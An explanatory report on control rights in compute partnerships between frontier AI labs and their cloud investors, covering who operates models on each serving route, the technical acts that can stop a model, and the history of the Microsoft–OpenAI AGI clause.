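# Control rights in compute partnerships between frontier AI labs and cloud investors

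## What is a compute partnership, and what counts as control?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Two of them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), run their models largely on other companies' computers, above all those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These three suppliers also own shares in the labs they serve, sell the labs' models to their own customers and build rival models. Anthropic called them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" in its October 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

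A cloud investor is a company that both invests in a lab and rents it computing capacity. A compute partnership is the set of agreements between the two, covering the investment, the lab's cloud spending, the licences to its models and the terms for selling them. Some of these agreements contain control rights, meaning contractual or ownership rights to decide, block, delay or end the hosting, release or use of a model. It is not obvious which company could stop a model when one trained it and the other owns the machines it runs on, and most of the contracts that would settle this are unpublished.

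### Why labs rent from their investors

Training a frontier model takes more hardware than a young company can buy. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then cost close to $1 billion to train and that he expected the cost to reach $5 to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, quote him in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the fullest official account of these deals. Computing has remained Anthropic's largest operating expense. It came to $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, citing Fortune.

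Google, Microsoft and Amazon have the cash and the credit history to build data centres on that scale. Muppidi and Huang write in *Future in motion*, a newspaper feature of November 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others because they lack both. Limited access to chips has also made labs rely on the cloud companies. As of January 2025, the AI chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design were not for sale, and a lab could use them only inside the designer's own cloud. That restriction has since loosened a little, and Anthropic now expects to obtain some of Google's chips, the Tensor Processing Units, through other providers as well.

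In a compute partnership, a cloud investor puts money into a lab and the lab promises to spend a set amount on that investor's cloud, so part of the investment comes back as revenue. FTC staff call this circular spending. Muppidi and Huang recount that after Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, the lab spent much of the money on their cloud services.

This is a fairly cheap way for the cloud company to take a risk. One cloud company noted in an internal document obtained by the FTC that even if its partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it in-house. At least one has said publicly that separate teams decide on the investment and the cloud contract. But documents from several of the companies suggested to FTC staff that the two were linked, and one company listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

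The investments and the cloud commitments were once similar in size. Public figures collected by FTC staff show that Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud. By 2026 the commitments were far larger than the investments. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, a press account of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, must pay the difference if it uses less, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. The same account puts Amazon's investment at $13 billion, less than an eighth of that sum. Most of the money will therefore have to come from customers, lenders and new shareholders, so "circular" now describes the deal's structure better than its amounts. Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers totaled about $895.4 billion when it listed on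 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

In one case, no cash needs to change hands. Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of the quarterly fees. The debt normally carries 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the principal instead of collecting. These terms come from contract text, which Rijo (2026) examines in detail in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

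A cloud investor that cut off its lab would immediately lose a very large customer and reduce the value of its own shares in the lab. The lab cannot easily leave either. This mutual dependence is not a control right, but it is a reason to expect each side to be slow to use whatever rights it has.

The oldest partnership, between Microsoft and OpenAI, began in 2019 with Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft has since given up that exclusivity. Under the amended terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030.

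| Partnership | First year | From the cloud investor | From the lab | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 2019 | $13.75 billion by October 2024; cloud capacity | Cloud spending; share of revenue; model licence; shares | Announcement by OpenAI; public figures collected by the FTC |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 2023 | $13 billion by October 2026, with more promised; cloud capacity | At least $110 billion of cloud spending; Claude for resale; non-voting shares | Press accounts of the prospectus in Mint and Hindustan Times |
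| Google–Anthropic | 2023 | $2.55 billion by January 2025, and more at the 2026 listing; cloud capacity | $121.3 billion of cloud spending; Claude for resale; non-voting shares | Public figures collected by the FTC; press accounts by Muppidi and Huang and The Tech Portal |
| Microsoft–Anthropic | By 2026 | Share purchase at the 2026 listing; cloud capacity | $44.9 billion of cloud spending; Claude for resale; shares | Press accounts by Muppidi and Huang, Hindustan Times and The Tech Portal |

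SpaceX can switch off the machines it rents to Anthropic, but it is a supplier and not a cloud investor, because press accounts describe a rental with no investment or model licence attached. According to the prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for capacity over terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once everything is in place. That total could exceed the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon.

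### From the chip to the user

An AI service depends on several layers, and someone could interrupt it at any of them. FTC staff count four: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. Analyzing control requires finer divisions, because the company that runs a data center may have no access to what a customer does on the servers inside it.

The lowest layer is the chips, which do the arithmetic. A data centre houses, powers, cools and connects them. A cloud account gives the lab its own credentials, quota of machines and billing for using hardware in the data centre that it does not own. Somebody then loads the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, onto those machines. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough hardware can run the model. An endpoint is the network address where software sends requests and receives the model's answers. The product, such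 as a chat app or a coding tool, is what the user sees.

The effect of an interruption depends on which layer of the computing stack it targets. Cutting the power stops everything in the data centre, including the work of customers unrelated to the lab. Closing a cloud account stops one customer. Taking down an endpoint leaves the weights in place, so the operator can open another. Deleting the weights removes one copy, and a frontier model in commercial use has many. According to UA.News, Anthropic spreads its workloads over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If so, no single supplier could stop every copy of Claude, though losing a large one would leave Anthropic with far less capacity for its users.

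Models reach those users by three routes. In a first-party service, the lab sells the model and runs it on rented capacity, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with the Claude API (which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude). In a partner-hosted service, a cloud company sells the lab's model through its own model platform, such as Amazon Bedrock. In a licensed product, a cloud company builds the lab's model into a product of its own, such as Microsoft Copilot. The company that operates the model varies by route, so the company able to stop it may vary too. For partner-hosted sales, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the lab. Hindustan Times reports that these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

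Anthropic is also trying to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Under a plan named Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the sites and power for data centres and operate them, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity inside. If the plan works, a competitor will no longer be able to switch off those machines, but someone other than Anthropic still will.

### Ability, right and duty

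A landlord usually keeps a key to the flat, so she is able to enter at any hour, but she may have no right to do so. Many leases allow entry only after notice, or only for repairs, and if she enters anyway, the tenant has a claim against her. If the lease lets her come in once a year to inspect the boiler, she has a right to inspect it, but she has no duty to do so unless the lease or the law also requires it.

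"Control" over an AI model can mean the ability to stop it, the right to stop it, or a duty to stop it. The owner of a data centre can stop a model that runs there by cutting the power or closing the account. Whether it has the right to do so depends on its contract with the lab and on any law that overrides the contract. It has a duty only if a promise or statute requires it to act when a defined event occurs. A cloud company could therefore have the ability and the right to stop a model, but no obligation to do so in an emergency.

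A lab can also have a right or a duty without being able to carry it out alone. Suppose a lab's contract entitles it to withdraw a model from a partner's product, but the partner holds the weights and runs the servers. The lab has to ask the partner to withdraw the model and, if the partner refuses, go to court, which is slow. Similarly, if the lab has promised a government to halt a dangerous model at once, it can fulfill that duty only with the partner's help.

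A cloud company could shut down a model even if its contract gave it no right to do so, and the legal consequences would come only afterwards. Those consequences could be heavy. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon ends only if Amazon materially breaches the contract, and a wrongful shutdown seems likely to qualify, though the contract's definition of a material breach is not public. A company with that much at stake will probably want its lawyers to agree before it acts, so the contractual right matters even to a company that could act without it.

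Anthropic's shares give its cloud investors little control, so any control right these investors hold over a model has to come from the commercial contracts. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a class of stock, Class N, that carries no votes except where the law requires them and is held mainly by "strategic business partners". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had an option to buy up to $10 billion of this class at the listing. Amazon has no votes, no board seat and no board observer. The co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust set up to guard the company's public mission elects a majority of the directors. A supplier in Amazon's position can still expect to have some influence, because Anthropic will need chips next year too, but only as long as Anthropic finds it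 worth listening.

Control rights also differ in what they cover. A right to delay the release of a new model does not apply to a model that is already running, and a right to suspend a customer's account may not extend to what the customer releases elsewhere.

### What the evidence can show

Contract text is the best evidence of control rights because only the exact wording establishes who may act, on what trigger and after how much notice. However, it doesn't show whether anyone has ever used a clause, and little of it is public. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its registration statement. Rijo's inventory of them includes a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but no cloud-service contract, which would be the first place to look for a right to suspend the lab's account. Anthropic also blacked out prices, revenue targets and units of capacity in the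 published agreements, as US rules permit for information that a company treats as confidential and not material.

Securities filings come next. In these, a company summarises its own contracts for investors and faces legal liability if it misleads them. Filings give detailed information on sums, dates and shareholdings, but usually less on operations. Regulators do not vouch for them, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

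Court exhibits are the emails, drafts and term sheets that come out in a lawsuit. They can show what executives wanted from a clause or how they understood it, which a filing rarely does. But each side picks exhibits to win its case, and a draft may differ from what the parties signed.

Regulators' reports rest on documents that companies had to hand over. The FTC staff saw non-public records of three partnerships, so they can establish that certain kinds of term existed. In most cases they cannot say publicly who held those terms, because they had to aggregate or anonymise what they learned, and much of the report refers to "at least one partnership". The companies' submissions end in September 2024, before the parties agreed many of the terms now in force.

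A company announcement is good evidence that a headline term exists but poor evidence of its limits. OpenAI summarized its amended agreement with Microsoft in five bullet points, including one that its products will ship first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. We would need the contract to know who decides that Microsoft cannot, and how long "first" lasts. A clause missing from an announcement may still be in the contract, because a company has no reason to advertise that its partner can cut off its compute.

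Press reports are often the earliest source and sometimes the only one, but readers cannot check what an unnamed informant says. Even reporters working from public filings reach different figures. Mint puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $13 billion, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts it at $18 billion, citing Amazon's quarterly report. The gap equals one $5 billion instalment of the financing Amazon has promised, which may explain it. Reports of the size of Amazon's stake also vary. Mint reports a cap of 12%, Hindustan Times reports about 9% on a fully diluted count, and Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, relaying TechCrunch, reports 14.7% after the listing. These may be different measures at different dates. Reports this imprecise could not settle a dispute over who may halt a model.

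The record is also better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic is the first frontier lab to list on a stock exchange, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts OpenAI's listing in 2027 at the earliest. Until OpenAI publishes its own prospectus, outsiders have to piece together its side of the Microsoft agreement from weaker sources.

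## Who operates the model in each way of serving it?

Labs and cloud companies publish detailed documentation on who runs each model. Business customers such as banks and hospitals need it to know whose staff can see their data. The companies write this documentation themselves, and it describes normal operation rather than a dispute. But customers rely on it for their own legal compliance, so it is fairly good evidence of whose accounts a model runs in.

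We can no longer tell who operates a model from where a customer bought it. For example, Amazon sells Claude in two forms. Amazon's staff run one and Anthropic's staff run the other.

### A request to the lab's own service

When someone types a question into ChatGPT or the Claude app, the lab's staff are in charge of every step, working inside the lab's own cloud account. The text travels over an encrypted connection to an address that belongs to the lab. A gateway program, configured by the lab's engineers, checks the user's account and usage limits, and filters may screen the text for dangerous requests. A scheduler then picks a server that already has the model's weights loaded in its chips' memory. The server computes an answer (a step called inference) and sends it back the same way.

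The cloud company controls the infrastructure that the lab's software runs on. On most rented servers it runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into virtual machines for different customers. Microsoft describes models as ordinary software inside these virtual machines, with no special power to break out of them. A cloud company can therefore do to a model whatever it can do to a tenant's other software. It can pause or end a virtual machine without logging in to it, and it can block traffic to and from the lab's addresses. The lab's engineers also sign in through the cloud's identity system, so a suspended account locks them out of the controls for their machines. A lab that rents whole physical servers may avoid the hypervisor, but the cloud company still controls the network, the sign-in system and the power supply.

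The host can stop a model much more easily than it can copy it, and encryption makes copying harder still. Labs and clouds normally encrypt weights on disk, and a key-management service controls access to the key. The cloud company often runs that service, but the tenant sets the permissions. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, when customers adapt a model and encrypt the result with their own key, Amazon Bedrock can use the key only through a grant, which is a recorded permission, and cannot decrypt the model without it. However, chips cannot usefully compute on encrypted weights at this scale, so the weights ordinarily sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs. Someone with deep enough access to the host could in principle copy them from there.

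Confidential computing closes most of that gap. The processor keeps the model in an isolated area of memory that the host's administrators cannot read, and it produces a signed report of the software running inside. The owner of the weights checks this report, a step called attestation, before releasing the decryption key. A lab could therefore run a model in another company's data centre without giving that company a readable copy.

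The host can still turn the machine off, because the isolation protects secrecy but not availability. However, confidential computing may give the lab some control over restarts. If the lab controls the release of the key, it can withhold the key the next time the servers start, leaving the host with working machines but no usable model. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google plans to add such protections to the OpenAI models on its cloud, but gives no detail on who would hold the keys.

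### When the cloud company runs the model

Amazon Bedrock is the best documented case. A customer's software signs its request with AWS credentials and sends it to an AWS address. AWS checks the customer's permissions and quota, runs the model and bills the customer. None of these steps requires Anthropic's staff or accounts.

AWS also prevents the lab from accessing the deployed model. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock manual, the Bedrock team owns and runs a "Model Deployment Account" for each model provider in every region where Bedrock operates. After a provider delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software into these accounts. Providers cannot enter the accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. The page does not mention weights by name, but Bedrock could not answer a request without them, so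 AWS must hold a copy. Claude on Bedrock could therefore probably keep answering if every system that Anthropic runs went offline.

Anthropic decides what to deliver to Bedrock, but the timing then depends on AWS. Anthropic's developer guide, *Claude Platform on AWS*, says that features reach Bedrock on Bedrock's release schedule. AWS also polices how the models are used. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Data retention*, AWS employees carry out any human review of customers' content and do not share it with the model's provider. Some providers require this review as a condition of access to their models, so a lab can influence how its partner polices a model without taking part in the policing itself.

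AWS also applies what it calls "zero operator access" to Bedrock, with exceptions for particular models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. This is part of its data security and does not imply a limit on what AWS staff can switch off.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models it sells on Azure, its cloud. It now groups them under the name Azure Direct Models on its Microsoft Foundry platform (formerly Azure AI Foundry). Microsoft states that it hosts these models in its own Azure environment and they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, including ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. OpenAI does not see the prompts or the answers. Microsoft's filters screen both, and its monitoring software checks for patterns of abuse. Authorised Microsoft employees may read what the software flags, and Microsoft can slow or suspend a customer's account if the abuse is severe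 or recurring.

So if OpenAI shut down ChatGPT, the same model could keep running on Azure. Microsoft last logged a change to that page in October 2025, before the two companies amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence under the amendment, so the hosting arrangement probably remains in place too.

Google has reorganised its platform more than the others. On 22 April 2026 it made Vertex AI, its platform for building with AI models, part of a larger product named Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The old name remains in places, including AnthropicVertex, the software developers still use to reach Claude there. Google now labels this Claude service "Google managed" to distinguish it from a newer one that Anthropic runs.

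In the Google-managed service, Google operates the model, sets quotas, governs data handling and bills customers. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* adds that Google also sets the retirement dates for models, which can differ from Anthropic's own schedule. Google can therefore keep offering a model after Anthropic has retired it elsewhere. Anthropic's list of models for this service still includes Claude Opus 4 and three other old models that are missing from its lists for Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud states that Anthropic's commercial terms still govern customers' use of Claude there. Anthropic's guide has no equivalent of the AWS statement that providers cannot enter the accounts, so the separation on Google's platform is less certain.

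Google began offering OpenAI's models to selected customers in October 2026. *구글 클라우드, 오픈AI 모델도 제공…"제미나이·클로드·GPT 한곳에"*, 김's article for the Korean news agency Newspim, reports that the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure and that every query passes through an isolated gateway. Help Net Security describes Google Cloud as processing the requests. That suggests Google's staff operate the models, but both are press accounts of a preview, and neither identifies who administers the servers.

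### When the cloud sells the model and the lab runs it

The three cloud companies now also sell versions of Claude that Anthropic itself operates. AWS launched its version, Claude Platform on AWS, in May (AWS, 2026). A request goes to an AWS gateway, which checks the customer's credentials and forwards an identity token to Anthropic. Anthropic sets the usage limits, runs the model and stores the content, while AWS handles the billing. The service's capacity pool is separate from those of Bedrock and Anthropic's own API.

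AWS describes this service as processing data outside the AWS security boundary. Anthropic nonetheless runs the model on AWS infrastructure, although it may still run inference elsewhere for workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026. The two statements are consistent if the boundary separates accounts that AWS administers from accounts that a tenant administers. On that reading, AWS has two points of control, the gateway and the physical machines behind it. Where Anthropic runs inference elsewhere, AWS has only the gateway.

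Buyers are most likely to mistake who operates a model in Microsoft Foundry, because its catalogue offers both OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs, and Claude, which Anthropic runs. A customer can choose to have Claude "Hosted on Azure" or "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both as services that Anthropic operates, differing only in the machines they run on. Microsoft confirms that, for the Azure option, Anthropic operates the inference, processes the data and provides the service-level agreement (the promise about uptime). Microsoft supplies the sign-in, the access controls and the bill. Under that option, Anthropic stores any prompts and answers it retains on Azure infrastructure, but it stores operational data, such as safety scores and usage records, on its own systems elsewhere.

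Only seven of the 18 Claude models listed for Foundry can run on Azure. All the models in the Fable and Mythos lines, which include Anthropic's most capable model for technical work, run only on "Anthropic infrastructure". Anthropic rents most of its capacity, so a request that a customer sends through Microsoft could well run on a machine owned by Amazon or Google. In that case Microsoft can cut off access through its own service but has no physical control over the model.

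Google's equivalent, the "Anthropic managed" option, became generally available on 23 October 2026 (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*). Customers sign in with Google credentials and pay through Google's marketplace, according to Google Cloud. The model still runs on Google's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, so here too the cloud company provides both the sign-in and the hardware. On the same page, Anthropic promises every Claude model at launch. Google Cloud already advertises Claude Fable 5.2, while Anthropic's list for the Google-managed service stops at Fable 5.1.

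A revenue figure for sales through cloud companies, such as the 48% reported for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, therefore does not measure how much of Claude the cloud companies run.

### When the model sits inside the partner's product

Users reach Microsoft Copilot through an application that Microsoft built, under a Microsoft account, and Microsoft decides which model answers each request. If the model is OpenAI's, Microsoft presumably serves it from its own Azure environment, as it does for Foundry customers. In that case, OpenAI's staff play no part in the request, and the user may not know which model replied.

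Anthropic probably runs the inference for Claude in Copilot, as it does in Foundry. *Anthropic Claude in Microsoft 365, Azure* (HubSite 365, 2026), a secondary source, reports that Anthropic has been a subprocessor for Microsoft since 7 January 2026, meaning that it handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Anthropic would hardly need that status if Microsoft ran Claude entirely by itself. If Anthropic does run the inference, it could refuse Copilot's requests, and Microsoft could send them to an OpenAI model instead.

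### The acts that stop a model

Someone who wants to stop a model can refuse new requests, revoke credentials, shut down running instances, cut the power or delete the weights. The rest of this section covers only who is able to do these things, not who has the right to.

Refusing new requests is the mildest of these acts and the easiest to target. Whoever runs a gateway can close it to everyone or to a single customer, region or model, and can reopen it in moments. Where the cloud sells a model that the lab runs, each company has a gateway and can close its own. Anthropic used this kind of control when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through Foundry. Microsoft told customers that access was solely at Anthropic's discretion.

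But closing the gateway leaves the weights loaded and may leave work in progress. In the Claude Managed Agents service, Claude works through long tasks by itself. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic lets these sessions run for up to six hours without user input, and on its own API it sets no such limit. Closing the gateway might not interrupt them, because the users' requests arrived before it closed. To stop them, the operator would have to refuse requests at the servers that hold the model, or end the sessions one by one.

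A customer's credentials let it send requests, while an operator's credentials let its staff and software manage the machines. Revoking a customer's credentials stops only that customer. If a cloud company revokes a lab's credentials, the lab is locked out, but a model already in memory can keep answering until its software needs permission to do something, such as fetch a file or start another server. Some credentials also expire on their own. Short-term keys for Claude Platform on AWS, for example, last at most 12 hours. Restoring access is usually quick if nobody has deleted the account.

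Ending the running instances stops the computation, including any agents at work. The operator can do this from its own account, and the owner of the machines can do it through the underlying infrastructure. The stored weights survive, as does the software that manages the servers. That software often replaces failed instances automatically, so anyone who wants the model to stay down must also disable the software or revoke its credentials. Restarting the model requires loading the weights back into memory, which is routine as long as the chips are still free. If the cloud company has given them to another customer, the lab may have to wait.

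Only the operator of a data centre, or its electricity supplier, can cut the power. Once the backup supply is also off, everything in the building stops, but the disks keep their contents. In most cases, a power cut at one site would move the traffic elsewhere, and users might not notice. Google's global endpoint for Claude sends requests to any region that has capacity, and "Global" deployments of Microsoft's Azure Direct Models can process a prompt in any geography where the model runs. Bringing a large site back takes hours at least, and some hardware may fail on restart.

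One party may be unable to delete every copy of the weights. Anthropic can delete every copy in its own accounts but not the Bedrock copy, because it cannot enter the account where AWS keeps it. If AWS deletes that copy, Anthropic can deliver another. Destroying the only decryption key has the same effect as deleting the file. Either way, a model already in memory keeps running until someone shuts down the instance. Deletion is irreversible only once everyone who holds a copy has taken part, including anyone with a backup.

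Customers can also get around a stop on one platform. The current Claude models are sold through several of these services, and Anthropic tells developers that they can run work on more than one platform and switch if one fails. Companies do this to survive ordinary outages, and it would work equally well against a deliberate stop.

The table below shows who performs each act on each route. "Host" means the company that owns or runs the machines, which is not always the company that sells the model. The entries for the first-party service follow from how cloud computing generally works, and the others come mainly from the companies' own documentation.

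| Route | Refuse new requests | Revoke credentials | End running instances | Cut power | Delete weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party service (ChatGPT, Claude API) | Lab; host, by blocking the network | Lab for its users; host for the lab's account | Lab; host | Host | Lab; host, for copies on its disks |
| Cloud sells, lab runs (Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Foundry, "Anthropic managed" Claude on Google Cloud) | Lab; selling cloud, at its own gateway | Selling cloud for customers' sign-in; host for the lab's account | Lab; host | Host | Lab; host, for copies on its disks |
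| Cloud sells and runs (Bedrock, Azure's OpenAI models, "Google managed" Claude) | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, for its own copy |
| Licensed product, OpenAI model (Copilot) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, for its own copy |
| Licensed product, Claude (Copilot) | Microsoft; probably Anthropic | Microsoft for its users; probably Anthropic for Microsoft's access | Probably Anthropic; host | Host | Probably Anthropic; host, for copies on its disks |
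| What keeps running | Loaded model, and perhaps agents at work | Loaded model, until it needs new permission | Copies on other machines; automatic replacements | Copies at other sites | Copies in memory and with other holders |
| How reversible | In moments | Quickly, if the account survives | Once chips are free and the weights reload | Hours or longer | Only from another copy |

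## What did the Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause do?

OpenAI licenses its models to Microsoft, which lets Microsoft run them on Azure and build them into Copilot. For most of the partnership, the licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to the point where the lab achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most paid work better than people can. Journalists called the terms that set this unusual limit the AGI clause.

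The 2019 contract is now public as a trial exhibit. The terms the companies added in 2023 are known mainly from press reports of leaked documents, and those reports conflict on some basic points.

### A licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI's charter defined AGI in April 2018, more than a year before Microsoft invested, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the companies announced their partnership in July 2019, OpenAI explained that it needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes both texts from OpenAI's website.

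Microsoft supplied $1 billion and computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI seems to have insisted on a limit at AGI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

The contract became public in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, took OpenAI and Microsoft to trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026). *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short note by Field (2026), reports that the agreement is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The note does not quote the terms that set out what happens once the definition is met.

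This wording nearly matches the charter's, but it says "a system" where the charter says "systems". Under the charter, several specialised models might qualify together, such as one that does legal work and another that writes software. The contract seems to require a single system that can do most economically valuable work. Perhaps nobody intended the difference, but Microsoft's lawyers could have used it.

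Microsoft's licence was narrow at first. The trial court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the 2019 agreement as giving Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for one year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 expanded Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. By early 2024 the licence covered all of OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, according to a complaint by Musk that HackerNoon republished. The AGI cutoff became more important as the licence expanded.

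The complaint also states that OpenAI's board was responsible for determining when the lab had reached AGI, and that the board had not yet made that finding. These are one side's allegations, but OpenAI's own later wording supports the first.

On this account, OpenAI's board would compare a new system with the definition. If the board found that it was AGI, the licence would not cover it, and Microsoft would have no right to run it, sell it or build it into a product. Models that OpenAI had already licensed were in a different position, because Microsoft held copies of at least some of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk in a text message in October 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" and had kept the freedom to release its work itself. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the message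 among the exhibits.

### The $100 billion test

In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. That year's agreement reportedly added a financial test, which the technology news site The Information described in December 2024. The parties would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison quotes this passage from The Information's report. The report relied on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, so the public wording is at least two steps removed from the contract.

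The test makes more sense given how OpenAI then paid its investors. They could receive profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would share only in what was left. The court's order lists Microsoft's caps: $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on the $2 billion of 2021, and $60 billion on the $10 billion of 2023. The caps total $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same figure as a goal in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023.

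If the $100 billion was the sum of the early investors' caps, Microsoft's cap made up more than nine-tenths of it. The test would then come close to measuring whether OpenAI's systems could pay Microsoft in full. This is uncertain because the order also cites testimony that OpenAI set the for-profit arm's overall cap "north of $250 billion" in 2019, and it is unclear how that number relates to the $100 billion.

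The target may also have been rising. The $60 billion cap was due to increase by 20% a year from January 2025. If the contract tied the test to the caps rather than a fixed sum, and the increase compounded, Microsoft's part alone would have reached about $181 billion in 2029.

OpenAI expected to make its first annual profit that year, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. A December 2024 article, *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*, put OpenAI's expected 2024 revenue at $4 billion. Even if all of that had been profit, OpenAI would have needed 25 years at that rate to reach $100 billion.

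### One system, two answers

Suppose that in early 2025 OpenAI finishes a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It keeps accounts, writes software, drafts contracts and plans deliveries, all with little supervision. After a month on sale, it has brought in $200 million, all of which OpenAI has spent on computing.

This system is AGI under the 2019 definition, which is based on performance, not income. Once the board declared it AGI, Microsoft would lose the right to use the new system and probably its successors. Microsoft would keep the models it already had, according to a press account, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025). It would presumably also keep its capped claim on OpenAI's profits, because that claim came from separate investment agreements. Copilot would continue to run on an older model while OpenAI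 sold a much better one.

Under the financial test, the answer depends on what "ability" means. If it refers to profits that OpenAI has already made, the system is nowhere near AGI, and Microsoft keeps its licence, which also covers the new system. If it refers to profits that the system could make in future, the two tests nearly agree, since a machine that can do most paid work could presumably earn $100 billion at some point. But somebody would have to forecast prices, computing costs and competition over many years. OpenAI would have had reason to present an optimistic forecast and Microsoft a pessimistic one, and the press accounts do not explain whose forecast would have counted.

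Conversely, a very popular chatbot might meet the financial test but not the 2019 definition, by earning $100 billion over time without being able to do most jobs.

Press accounts differ on how the two tests combined. The Decoder describes the profit requirement as an addition to the definition, so a system had to meet both. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* gives the profit figure as the only test. Ticong writes that either a declaration of AGI or a set level of profitability could end Microsoft's access to later models. The table applies each reading to the two systems.

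| Trigger | Outperforms people at most work but has earned little | Has earned $100 billion but cannot do most work |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 definition alone | Microsoft loses new models | Microsoft keeps access |
| Profit alone (*Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*) | Microsoft keeps access, unless a forecast counts | Microsoft loses new models |
| Both together (The Decoder) | Microsoft keeps access, unless a forecast counts | Microsoft keeps access |
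| Either one (Ticong) | Microsoft loses new models | Microsoft loses new models |

The Decoder's reading is the most plausible. The Information wrote that AGI would be achieved "only when" the systems had this earning power, which makes it necessary but does not make it sufficient. Ticong's "or" comes from a later summary that does not cite the documents.

A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, according to The Decoder. If this is right, Microsoft would have kept the new system under both tests, and the argument over definitions would have mattered only for technology developed after 2030.

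### Who could invoke it, and what it ended

The accounts also disagree on which company held the power. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that Microsoft had to determine whether OpenAI had reached AGI. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* reports that Microsoft also had the right to terminate the agreement at that point. Musk's complaint and Ticong both say the decision belonged to OpenAI's board.

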